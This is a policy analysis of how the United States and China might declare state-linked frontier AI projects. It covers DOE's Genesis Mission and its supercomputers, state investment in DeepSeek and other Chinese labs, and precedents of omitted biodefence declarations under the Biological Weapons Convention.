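In July 2026 the Department of Energy selected 278 research teams from 342 institutions. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (Department of Energy, 2026) reports that universities led 168 of the teams, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. Selection only opened negotiations, and the department could still withdraw any award. In October it announced 12 larger awards, worth $159 million in total, and six smaller ones. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department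 of Energy, 2026) gives the first-year total as 297, although 278 and 18 make 296, a small discrepancy that a suspicious foreign reader would still ask about.

The department also showed the platform in a pre-recorded video in July. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a single sign-on for all partners and a Model Access Gateway that lets researchers choose a commercial frontier model and start using it without waiting for a purchase order.

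Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, described it as "limited by funding" in a November interview for FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. He said this although about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and companies had promised $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help. About 70 organisations had joined the mission's consortium. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a White House request for a $1.2 billion AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap Genesis-related work in three Energy Department offices at about $468 million.

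Much of the money isn't new. IFP, a Washington think tank, found that most of the funding for the department's early Genesis awards came from its regular annual budget, including money for work already under way. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, thinks the department is relabelling existing funds. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil has rejected a related charge, that his office is diverting research money to the mission. For a declaration, this dispute matters less than the risk that a rival could add $5 billion to $2.5 billion and mistake the total for new spending on frontier AI.

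### Companies' models and scientific models

Scientists who use the gateway are only users of AI, so their work needs no entry unless a laboratory trains a company's model further and adds more than 10^25 FLOP of its own. The companies' contributions don't make their models government models, because the companies are supporting the government rather than receiving its support.

A contribution could still create a link if it came with unusual access, such as letting the laboratories use a model months before its release or a version without the normal restrictions. If the department had a right to this access, the combination rule would require a full entry for the developer's model. The department should therefore check the terms of each partnership. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) describes Oracle's agreement as non-binding and Nvidia's as a memorandum of understanding, which suggests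 that at least some of the early agreements gave the government few enforceable rights.

Most of the 297 projects apply AI to a particular scientific problem, and some train models for it. One of the October awards will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold so that researchers can train models on it. Others will simulate a fusion device, manage underground geothermal reservoirs and help physicists calculate how particles behave. These projects call for narrow models or agents built from existing models, so they need no entries.

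The department's language makes the projects sound more alarming. Its October announcement replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" almost throughout, two weeks after the White House had adopted the term for its dialogue with China. A Chinese official could read that Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory, will use "SI" to design microchips for extreme conditions such as space and high radiation. Gil had given a plainer account in February, when he complained in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that discussion of the mission was "overly centric on the AI", which he regards as an instrument for science and engineering.

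The size of the awards supports Gil's account. By July the department had allocated $250 million to the 278 teams, an average of about $900,000 each. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for an H100 chip, a team that spent its whole award on computing could perform about 6 × 10^23 operations, a sixteenth of the 10^25 threshold. The October awards average about $13 million, enough for about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is close to the threshold, but these teams also have to pay scientists and run experiments.

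However, besides their grants, the teams can use the laboratories' computers, so an official would need to check allocations of computing time as well as budgets.

The harder cases are models that start in one science and become general. Gil has spoken of training large language models on data from the laboratories' simulations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). A language model that has learned physics, chemistry and biology, and can also write software and plan experiments, is no longer narrow. The department launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative in August 2026, and the same test should apply to any model the initiative produces. A general model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP needs its own programme sheet, even if its purpose is purely scientific.

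### Computers large enough for a frontier run

The department announced several new machines in October 2025, a month before Trump signed the order. Four of them matter most for the unclassified side of the mission. The last column of the table assumes that each machine does nothing else, uses 16-bit numbers and achieves 40% of its peak speed.

| Machine and laboratory | AI chips | Status in late 2026 | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
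|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | No delivery date announced | 12 days |
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Promised for early 2026; still in planning that summer | 116 days |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | Just over 4,000 AMD MI355X | Open to scientists since November | 289 days |
| Discovery, Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X, number not announced | Delivery expected in 2028 | Unknown |

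The figure for Solstice depends heavily on the chip speed used. Nvidia promised 2,200 exaflops for Solstice and Equinox together, or 2 × 10^16 operations per second per chip. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* points out that this speed is almost certainly for very low-precision arithmetic, perhaps with 4-bit numbers. Developers usually train with 8 or 16 bits. The table assumes that a Blackwell chip runs at an eighth of the advertised speed with 16-bit numbers. Using the advertised speed would give 35 hours instead of 12 days.

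Solstice would pass the site test with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, but Equinox would pass only with 8-bit numbers. In 90 days, Equinox could perform about 8 × 10^25 operations with 16-bit numbers, just below the site threshold of 10^26, or twice as many with 8-bit numbers. The form should specify which format counts. The 8-bit speed is the better choice as long as developers train in that format, because a rule based on the 16-bit speed would leave out sites that can in practice exceed the threshold.

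It is less clear when Solstice will exist. E&E News' *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* reported in 2025 that the department had given no cost or delivery date for Solstice, and that Equinox would arrive in the first half of 2026. By mid-2026 Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both as "in the planning stages". In a statement issued by AMD in November, an Oak Ridge official called Lux the first major addition to the department's computing for the mission, which suggests that Equinox was not yet running.

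In July Argonne asked companies how they might help build a National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center on its grounds, with about 100,000 chips and Nvidia as a partner. Solstice has the same laboratory, size and supplier, so the centre may be Solstice under a new name, but Argonne has not announced this. If they are the same, a foreign analyst who counted both would count the same chips twice. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the first phase needs at least $6 billion of private investment over 18 months. Investors may be able to reserve computing time in return. Argonne has also asked for ideas on who should govern the centre and how to divide its capacity, according to *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (Washington Technology, 2026).

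The site would be on government land inside a government laboratory, but the government would not be the main user if private investors reserved 80% of the chips. What the United States has to declare will therefore depend on Argonne's agreement with its investors. A drafter would do well to ask how much of the computing time the laboratory controls, how much companies control, and the name of any company that controls more than a quarter of it.

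Lux already works in this way. Half of its time goes to the Genesis Mission and the rest is for sale (TechRadar, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, 2026). AMD, which supplied the chips and part of the money, will be one of the paying users. The machine is too small to pass the site test, even at its 8-bit speed. But the smallest package a company can buy, 175,000 node-hours over six months, comes to roughly 10^25 operations at that speed. A tenant could therefore train a model near the technical threshold on a government supercomputer without the laboratory knowing what it was. If the tenant paid the normal rate, the purchase would not be a state link. The laboratory would still need to ask what the tenant was training, because a foreign reader may assume that whatever runs at Oak Ridge belongs to the government.

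National laboratories also reveal a gap in the site test, which covers projects that are the main user of a large site. Solstice may serve hundreds of teams, each with no more than a few per cent of its time. No project would then be the main user, and the largest government AI computer in the country would stay off the list. The rule should treat the public body that allocates a machine's time as its main user. That body should list the site if it reserves the machine mainly for AI and some of that work is general-purpose.

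### One line, 297 lines or a few

The simplest entry would be a single line for the whole mission, listing the responsible office, a telephone number and the total budget. A reader in Beijing would learn whom to call after an incident and would see billions of dollars, 17 laboratories and about 40,000 scientists and engineers. But he could not tell how much of this effort goes into general-purpose models. The line would not change even if Argonne trained a frontier model in 2028.

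A single entry for the mission would also depend on its name lasting. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reports that Gil wants Congress to write the mission into law so that it survives changes of government. If a later president dropped the name, the entry could disappear from the declaration even if the computers kept running.

The opposite approach, which gives the longest of the three declarations, is to list all 297 projects. This looks candid, and most of the information is already public, but the list would omit the supercomputers, including Solstice, because the 297 are awards to research teams and the department is acquiring the machines through separate partnerships. A less serious problem is the list's length. The reader would learn a good deal about American research on fusion, rare earths and quantum computing, but he would have to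 go through almost 300 entries to find out that few, if any, involve frontier AI, and he might suspect that someone had hidden an important project among them.

Listing only the sites and training efforts above the threshold avoids both problems. Readers would see where a frontier run could take place, how many chips the laboratory had and who controlled them, and they could compare the entry with satellite photographs. But the list might be empty for 2026, because Solstice does not exist yet, Lux is too small, and the department has announced no training run above 10^25 FLOP. A Chinese official who had heard an American president compare the mission to the Manhattan Project would find it hard to believe that the United States had nothing to declare.

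The state should list whatever passes the threshold and add a short note on the umbrella programme, so that other governments can tell how the declaration treats a programme they know by name. The note for 2026 might look like this, though only the department could confirm the answers.

| Question | Possible answer for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Umbrella programme | Genesis Mission; Department of Energy, Office of the Under Secretary for Science, with a telephone number |
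| Work below the threshold | 297 research projects; use of companies' models through a gateway |
| Training above 10^25 FLOP, in 2026 or planned for 2027 | None |
| Sites above the threshold | None in operation; about 100,000 chips planned at Argonne, with no completion date |
| Classified part | Yes, under the National Nuclear Security Administration; not included in the answers above |

The note takes a few minutes to read, and the reader can check or ask about each answer. If "None" became "One" the following year, he would notice at once. Naming the planned site early matters for the same reason as at the Ohio campus. The note should include a budget total only if the department can separate new money from old and public money from companies' contributions.

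### The classified part

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons. Its laboratories take part in the public side of the mission and received some of the July awards. The NNSA also has a secret role, and Jamison reports that it will concentrate on classified AI development, data management and advanced model capabilities. According to Lockwood, the Energy Department collected outside ideas on "transformational AI capabilities for national security" in January 2026.

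Public and secret work can share staff, software and even models. A laboratory might train a model on open scientific data, copy it to a closed network and continue training it there on weapons data. BISI's *The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research* notes that the order contains no public rule on when a model derived this way becomes classified. Without a public rule, a project could move from public to secret mid-year, and its entry would disappear without explanation.

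The division also makes it harder to total the computation used to train one line of models, because officials on the public side may not be allowed to know how much the classified stage used. Officials on the classified side can see both figures, so they should calculate the total and decide whether the model needs an entry.

The NNSA is already fairly open about its computers. In June 2026 the company that supplied the network for Lynx, a machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, announced that the machine had 952 nodes and served the agency's weapons simulation programme (Jamison 2026, *Cornelis Networks Deploys Lynx Supercomputing Cluster at LLNL*). An NNSA official commented on Lynx by name. The location, size and owner of such machines are often public, although their calculations remain secret.

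El Capitan, also at Livermore, may be large enough for a frontier run. HotHardware gives its peak speed as 2,746 petaflops with the 64-bit numbers that physicists use for simulation. If its chips are about 16 times faster with 16-bit numbers, it could perform 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, more than the site test requires. The NNSA uses El Capitan mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, so the test would not require an entry. But a rival cannot see what the machine is doing and would have to trust what the United States says about it.

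The public note should therefore state that the mission has a classified part, name the agency responsible for it and explain how to reach that agency. It should also state whether the other answers include classified work. Otherwise "None" in the row on training could mean either that the United States had no frontier run or only that it had no unclassified one, and an American official could later defend whichever meaning was convenient. This would reveal no secret, because the government has already made the NNSA's role public.

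The note should not give the classified part's budget, tasks or share of a shared machine. Giving the exact open share can also reveal the classified share. If the department declared that open projects used 80% of a machine like Equinox and that no one else rented time on it, a reader would know that the remaining 20% was classified and could calculate that it amounted to as much as 6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. For a machine that does both kinds of work, the department could instead give the open share as a range, such as "more than half". A classified project that passes the threshold by itself needs an existence-only entry, separate from the note on the Genesis Mission.

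## Applying the tests to China's state-directed laboratories and companies

China's leading AI developers range from laboratories that governments set up to companies whose founders still own most of the shares. Nearly all of them have some tie to the Chinese state, so an official in Beijing would mostly have to decide which ties are strong enough to matter.

### From public laboratories to private companies

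Regional governments back most of the public laboratories. Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in 2020 with the city's support. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou are provincial laboratories, and the technology company Alibaba co-founded Zhejiang Lab. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has support from both the city and the national science ministry. All four are tied to the state, since regional authorities count as part of it.

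| Developer | Who stands behind it | Evidence of frontier work in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | City government | Good: two large models released by September |
| Peng Cheng, Zhejiang Lab, Beijing Academy | Regional governments and partners | No clear public evidence |
| China Telecom's AI company | State-owned parent | Weak: its newest open model is small |
| Zhipu (also called Z.AI) | Founders, public shareholders and local state investors | Good: GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters |
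| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Good: a model with 1.6 trillion parameters |
| Alibaba | Public shareholders | Fair: the Qwen models and its own AI chips |
| Moonshot | Founders and private investors | Fair: Kimi K3 |

Much of this evidence comes from the National Supercomputing Internet, an official network that connects computing centres and distributes models. *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区* (赵, 2026) describes six models that appeared there within a month. One was China Telecom's Xing4.0, which has 29 billion parameters but uses 4 billion of them for each token. Only these active parameters count in the 6 × P × D formula, so Xing4.0 would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. China Telecom clearly belongs to the state, but this model is far too small to declare.

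DeepSeek's largest published model uses 49 billion parameters per token and would reach 10^25 FLOP if trained on about 34 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a leading developer. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) cites an unnamed analyst who believes that the company is already training a model with more than 2 trillion parameters, and that most leading Chinese models will have 5 to 8 trillion by 2027. The analyst is only guessing, but the technical test also covers plans for the coming year, and DeepSeek very probably passes it.

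The evidence for Moonshot is mainly commercial. The Straits Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026) counts the company among Anthropic's direct competitors and reports a valuation of about $50 billion. That valuation suggests that Moonshot can afford a large training run, but not that it has carried one out. The best-known evidence for the Beijing Academy is Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. It dates from 2021, so it is little evidence of the academy's current work.

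Chinese institutions also blur the boundary between public and private work by building on each other's open models. Shanghai AI Laboratory trained its Atria Dawn Preview from Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Nex-AGI, which the Shanghai Innovation Institute started, built its largest model on a DeepSeek model. Under the technical test, each institution counts only the training it added. Nex-AGI would have to add about 34 trillion tokens of its own for the model to pass the computation threshold, and extra training of this kind normally uses far fewer.

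### State links without a close American counterpart

**Guidance funds.** Chinese governments invest in favoured industries through guidance funds, which are public funds that often invest in other funds. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts their committed capital at 7.7 trillion yuan, or about $1.1 trillion. Nearly a quarter of the money from 2000 to 2023 went to AI-related firms. In 2024, after foreign and private investors had retreated, state-owned capital made up 82% of new contributions to Chinese venture funds. An any-link rule would therefore cover almost every young AI company that had raised money from a Chinese fund.

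It is harder to say how much control this money gives the state. Wang, who works with the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the investors and the terms of government funding now have a disproportionate effect on what gets built. But she also explains that managers of national funds rarely invest directly, and often leave the choice to regional funds or private venture firms. Ministry officials may have chosen the industry without having heard of the company. For a declaration, the official should trace the money through these layers and count it, but should treat it as direction only if the investment contract gives the state a say in the research.

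In January 2025 China's industry and finance ministries created the National AI Industry Investment Fund with 60 billion yuan, about $8.2 billion, to invest in young companies throughout the AI supply chain. It is easier to classify than a regional guidance fund because it is national, invests only in AI and can appear in a company's share register under its own name.

**Special management shares** are small state holdings, typically 1%, that come with unusual rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, along with the right to appoint one of its three directors. Officials later took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary. One view is that these shares are for supervising online news and video, and give the state little say over anything else. The other is that a director who answers to the government can pass on instructions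 about any subject. The combination rule can deal with both views, because a special right is enough on its own if it applies to the company that develops the model or to its parent, while a seat on the board of a subsidiary that runs a video site shouldn't count.

Chinese law requires companies to let the Communist Party organise among their staff. In state-owned companies, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them. In private companies, it has a weaker formal role, guiding the firm and overseeing its compliance with the law. Some scholars see the committees as a permanent way for the Party to reach any manager, whoever owns the shares. Others think that private firms set them up largely to show loyalty, and that they deal mostly with training and staff events. If the mere existence of a committee counted as a state link, the test would cover almost every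 large company in China, including foreign-owned ones, and would not help a drafter distinguish between them. A committee's formal right to approve research or management decisions should count as control.

**Public computing.** HK01's *2026年世界人工智慧大會上海揭幕 國產十萬卡AI集群亮相* (2026) describes a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips from the supercomputer maker Sugon. The cluster is connected to the national computing network through the National Supercomputing Internet. If its chips match the 8-bit speed of those in Huawei's newest system, it could perform 10^26 operations in about 30 days at 40% utilisation, so it would pass the site test. Whoever allocates its time should list it, as with Solstice at Argonne. Many local governments subsidise companies' computing bills. Like general tax relief, a subsidy open to every company should not count, but a block of chips reserved for one developer should.

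**Limits on staff.** Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that agencies had begun requiring some AI specialists at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that officials choose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that by September the government had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives. Separate rules on exit bans, in force since 15 September, cover possible breaches of industrial and technological security. Both accounts of the travel approvals rely on unnamed sources, and neither establishes how many employees are affected. The power to keep researchers in the country makes it harder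 for them to refuse an official's request, but it doesn't by itself give officials control over which models they train.

### How much of DeepSeek the state owns

DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026, when it held two rounds. Liang himself put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan raised in the first, in June, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). Many observers had expected the state's semiconductor fund to lead that round. The other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years. The only exception was the national AI fund, which paid 1 billion yuan, bought its shares directly, kept its votes and could sell when it liked, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek完成首輪融資 傳獲超過500億人民幣*, relaying The Information. The company register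 in July showed that the fund held about 0.28% (东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026)).

State investors played a much larger part in the second round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions had invested. The Chinese outlet Zhidongxi has summarised the article's figures.

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, autumn 2026 |
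|---|---|---|
| Total raised | About 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Share from state investors | About 2% | About 27% |
| From the national AI fund | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |

Register entries in November support this. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, lists 31 new partners in the holding company through which most second-round investors hold their DeepSeek shares. China Mobile has 7.65% of the holding company and China Telecom has 2.87%. Investors connected with the state insurer China Life and the investment bank CICC also have stakes. The holding company owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, so China Mobile's economic interest in DeepSeek is about 1.3%.

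Based on these reports, the state holds an estimated total of roughly 4.9% of DeepSeek. State investors' 27% share of the second round is about 28.5 billion yuan, or 4.6% of the company's 615.5 billion yuan valuation. The national AI fund's shares from June add about 0.2% after dilution.

Its voting power is much smaller. 杨 reports that a company 99% owned by Liang still manages the second-round holding company, so China Mobile and the other investors do not vote the holding company's DeepSeek shares. The newly registered capital exceeds the holding company's part by about 0.16% of DeepSeek, almost exactly what 1 billion yuan would buy at the new valuation. The national AI fund therefore probably invested directly again, and would now have about 0.4% of the votes. Liang's own stake fell from 81.65% to 67.4%, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest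 fundraising* (2026).

The negotiations also suggest that the state investors did not get the terms they wanted. People close to the deal told 杨 that investors who asked for better terms usually heard that there was no room to negotiate and received little information about the company. One state investor stayed out because its rules did not let it invest through such a structure.

The state may have other small holdings. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) found that several large banks, including Bank of China and ICBC, had indirect stakes through the National Green Development Fund. The size of these stakes is unclear, but another 0.15% would take the state's total past 5%, the illustrative threshold in the combination rule.

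### Two cases under the four rules

Shanghai AI Laboratory easily passes the state test but may not pass the technical one. Its Intern-S2 model matches closed models such as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of mathematical proof, according to 赵, while Atria Dawn Preview had the best score on five of 16 tests and came second on three. In October the laboratory said Intern-S2 had helped prove a long-standing mathematical conjecture, and the proof then passed a formal check (雷峰网's *上海AI实验室"书生-S2"大模型进入前沿数学研究流程*). These results show that the models are capable, but not how much computation the laboratory used. For Atria Dawn, the computation behind Zhipu's original model doesn't count.

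The laboratory might still have to declare Intern-S2 under the third technical condition, which covers a model that matches a listed one in the government's own tests. The condition does not specify how broad the match must be. A model that equals a listed one in mathematics but trails it in everything else is closer to a scientific tool, so the drafter should require a match across several fields, including software and long tasks that agents carry out.

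If the laboratory's work passes, all four rules probably require China to declare it. The city's support is a link. Public money is likely to cover far more than 10% of the cost, though the official would have to confirm this from the budget. Control is slightly less obvious, because China could argue that scientists, not officials, direct the laboratory. TV Santiago's *Laboratorio chino lanza plataforma de IA enfocada en la investigación* (2026) reports that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, described academic committees that give young researchers a larger role in setting scientific priorities and allocating resources. But a government that appoints the director and approves the budget has control even if it never chooses an experiment. The same is true of an American national laboratory managed by a contractor.

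By contrast, DeepSeek very probably passes the technical test but has weak links to the state. It also has enough money to pass the site test. By October, a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips cost about 19 million yuan in China. At that price, and at the speed assumed earlier for Argonne's Blackwell chips, about a quarter of DeepSeek's second funding round would buy enough computing to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days.

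| Rule | Shanghai AI Laboratory, if above the technical threshold | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Any link | Declared | Declared, because of the national AI fund's shares |
| Public money at least 10% of cost | Declared, if the budget is mainly public | 1.3% if only the national AI fund's money counts; 19% if state-owned companies' money does too |
| Control only | Declared | Not declared |
| Combination of links | Declared | One lesser link is clear; a second is in doubt |

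The percentages under the funding rule use the money DeepSeek raised in both rounds as a stand-in for its costs. They differ depending on whether a state-owned company's investment counts as public money, a question the Larkfield example did not raise. China Mobile earns its income from telephone customers, as a private operator does. But if its investments never count, a government can support a laboratory through its telephone company and report no funding. It would be best to treat such an investment as a public shareholding, and to count it as funding only when the government told the company to make it.

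The national AI fund's investment of 2 billion yuan, about $300 million, is well above the combination rule's $100 million threshold, so it counts as one lesser link. China would have to give DeepSeek a full entry if there were a second. The state's shareholding is a tenth of a percentage point below the 5% needed to count. There is no public evidence of a large government contract, or of favourable terms for the data centre that DeepSeek is reportedly building at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, though a Chinese official could check both. On the public evidence, China could leave DeepSeek off the main list because of the small shortfall in shareholding, and few Americans would accept that as a good reason.

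The travel approvals do not fit any item in the rule, because they are a veto over people and the rule mentions only special rights of access or veto over a project. Adding them as another lesser link would be reasonable, and DeepSeek would then need a full entry.

### The dispute over equal treatment

Some Americans would reject applying these tests to China. They would argue that China should declare every project above the technical threshold, whatever the shareholdings and contracts, because its government can direct any Chinese company when it wants to. China's intelligence law obliges organisations to help the intelligence services. In 2026 Beijing made Meta give up its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, and reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country. The Straits Times notes that in November the securities regulator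 reportedly told investment banks informally to pause stock market listings. An instruction like that may leave no document that a foreign reader, or even a Chinese official filling in the form, could find.

Chinese officials could answer that the American government has similar powers and uses them. US laws let the president require companies to prioritise government orders, and the ban on foreign users of Anthropic's models took effect without the company's consent. Several American laboratories have defence contracts. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* (2026) compared the reported US talks on buying shares in OpenAI and other laboratories with the Chinese national fund's plan to invest in DeepSeek. If a state must declare every project it has the power to direct, the US would have to declare every large American developer too.

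An American company can challenge an order in court and criticise it in public, while a Chinese company that did so would take a much greater risk, so "private" is a weaker assurance in China. That is a reason to doubt what a Chinese entry claims, but it does not help an official decide which entries to write. Counting powers a government has not used would put every project on both lists, and readers could no longer tell which companies a government was already involved in. China would also never agree to a rule that counted unused powers only for China.

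Short entries for private projects could settle much of the dispute, since they would put a company on the list without calling it the state's. However, the higher threshold suggested earlier for private work, 10^26 FLOP, could affect Chinese and American companies unevenly. DeepSeek's published model would have to be trained on about 340 trillion tokens to reach it. If China classed DeepSeek as private, the company could drop out of the exchange while American companies with more chips stayed in. Using 10^25 FLOP for private projects as well would remove most of China's incentive to argue about the label. The lists would be longer, but all the additions would be short entries.

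### One wording for both countries

The combination rule needs four additions before it can give the same answer to the same facts in Beijing and Washington.

1. "The state" includes regional and local authorities, companies and funds that any of them control, and any organisation whose instructions public officials must follow.
2. The state adds up the shares that all these bodies hold, directly or through funds, and reports its votes separately.
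3. A government power counts once a public body has used it on a particular developer, its models or its staff because of their AI work. An order about who may use a model, or when the developer may release it, is enough alone. An order about where staff may travel or what they may publish is a lesser link.
4. Duties and benefits that apply to companies in general do not count. Examples are ordinary licences, tax relief, computing subsidies and having a Party committee.

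The next table applies this wording to companies in both countries, assuming that each company's work is above the technical threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It includes only links that are public or that news organisations have reported.

| Developer | Links that count | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | National AI fund's money; travel approvals for staff | Full |
| Zhipu | Local state investment | Short, or full if there is a second link |
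| Alibaba | Travel approvals for staff | Short, unless there is a second link |
| Moonshot | None clearly reported | Short |
| OpenAI | Government contracts | Short, or full if the government buys 5% |
| Anthropic | Order restricting foreign users | Full |

Each country has a company with a full entry for reasons the other's officials would recognise. The same wording would apply if either government adopted the other's measures. If Washington required OpenAI's researchers to ask permission before travelling, OpenAI would have a second link and need a full entry. If Beijing stopped foreigners from using DeepSeek's models, DeepSeek would need one even without state investors.

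Neither the American nor the Chinese government would like every result of these tests. American officials might object that the tests give more weight to a public order than to travel approvals that China has never announced. An order about the model itself is stronger evidence of government control over it, but the objection has some force, because a government that acts openly will find it harder to leave its orders off the form. The form should therefore ask whether any public body gave the developer or its staff a binding instruction during the year, and require a yes or no.

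Beijing would probably resist the last part of the first addition, because it is mainly meant to cover the Communist Party. Without it, an instruction from a Party committee to a laboratory's director would not formally be an act of the state, even though the director would have to obey. The clause is worded neutrally and does not single out the Party, which gives China a way to accept it. It places little burden on the United States, because American officials do not take binding instructions from a political party.

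## How earlier agreements let states leave out sensitive activities

Even a government that accepts all these tests will have AI projects it does not want to describe to its rivals. Governments have faced the same problem with biological defence, submarine fuel, nuclear weapons work, chemical protection and military bases, and have handled it in five ways. They have said nothing about the sensitive work, exempted it from the ordinary rules after giving notice, reserved a general right to exclude it, reported it without details, or closed certain places to inspectors.

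### Silence about biological defence

The form for declaring biological defence programmes has no entry for secret work, so a state that wants to hide a project leaves it out. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed three secret American projects, called Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) reports that the United States had declared none of them.

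The CIA began Clear Vision in 1997 to study how other countries might deliver germs. Battelle, a military contractor in Ohio, built copies of a Soviet bomblet (a small bomb that a warhead releases in large numbers) and tested how well they spread their contents. Enemark reports in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that the bomblets contained harmless substitutes for germs. In Project Bacchus, a Defense Department agency spent $1.6 million on a small germ factory in the Nevada desert, using only equipment on open sale. The agency hoped to find a pattern in the purchases that would help intelligence services recognise such a factory, but it found no pattern. The plant produced about two pounds of harmless bacteria similar to anthrax.

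Project Jefferson included a plan to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had made resistant to a vaccine, and to test the American vaccine against it. Enemark writes as if American scientists had made the strain by early 2001, but in September the Pentagon said it had not yet done so, and Zanders and colleagues date its approval of the work to October. The anthrax work was therefore not yet due for declaration. The clearer omissions are Clear Vision, Bacchus and a project revealed that December. In that project, Army scientists in Utah had been making small batches of dried anthrax since the early 1990s to test detectors and decontamination methods.

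The United States was otherwise more open than most members of the Biological Weapons Convention. Independent researchers counted 18 facilities, 1,063 staff and about $88 million in yearly funding in its figures for 1998. It had also declared work at a Battelle laboratory in Ohio, so a foreign official could have learned from the form that Battelle worked on biological defence, but not that it was testing a bomb.

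American officials argued that the projects were legal because they were defensive. The convention lets states work with germs for protective purposes, the bomblet had no fuse, and the Nevada plant made nothing dangerous. Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* reports that Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said lawyers had reviewed the work and officials had briefed Congress. Officials defended the secrecy by arguing that openness would show enemies where American defences were weak.

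Critics disputed the legal argument, especially for Clear Vision. The first paragraph of the convention's Article I allows germs in quantities that protective purposes justify. The second bans weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" and makes no exception for defence. Enemark points out that a rifle is still designed to fire bullets even if someone uses it to stir paint. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, also read the second paragraph as a complete ban. This reading fits the text better than the CIA's, although no international body has ruled on the question.

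The argument for secrecy was weaker still. Rosenberg (2003), in *Defending Against Biodefence*, argued that the United States could have declared the projects and kept only the sensitive results secret. The Pentagon's announcement after the leak that it had lost no critical information supports her argument. She also suggests that the projects were missing from the forms because officials seem to have assumed that only the Defense Department's official biodefence programme counted, although the CIA and other agencies were doing similar work. If she is right, a narrow definition of the national programme caused part of the gap, and a clearer form could have closed that part.

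It is hard to measure how much trust the United States lost. Brugger found little public reaction abroad, but a European official told him that many Europeans were concerned that other countries could now more easily pass off suspect work as defence. Rosenberg reports that allies would have objected openly if the 11 September attacks had not followed a week later. The number of states submitting forms kept rising, from 30 in 1987 to 71 in 2010, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *What reporting requirements do we need for the BWC?* (2011), but a state may submit its own form without believing those of other states.

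The timing encouraged suspicion, because the leak came six weeks after the United States rejected the draft protocol and its planned visits by inspectors. *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2001) described American anxiety that even a mild protocol would expose the country's own biodefence work. Clarke denied that the secret projects had anything to do with the rejection. This may have been true, but a government will find it hard to convince anyone if it has just refused inspections and is then found to have left projects off its forms.

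South Africa's Project Coast shows that other states may also let an omission pass. The apartheid government ran this chemical and biological weapons programme from 1981 to 1995, largely for use against the African National Congress and its supporters. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission later held a public hearing on it, and in 2002 a 300-page report documented its offensive research. The convention has a form, Form F, for declaring past offensive and defensive programmes. But by 2014, when Brian Rappert and Chandré Gould published their paper *Biological Weapons Convention*, South Africa had still not declared the offensive work, and other states had hardly mentioned the omission at the convention's meetings.

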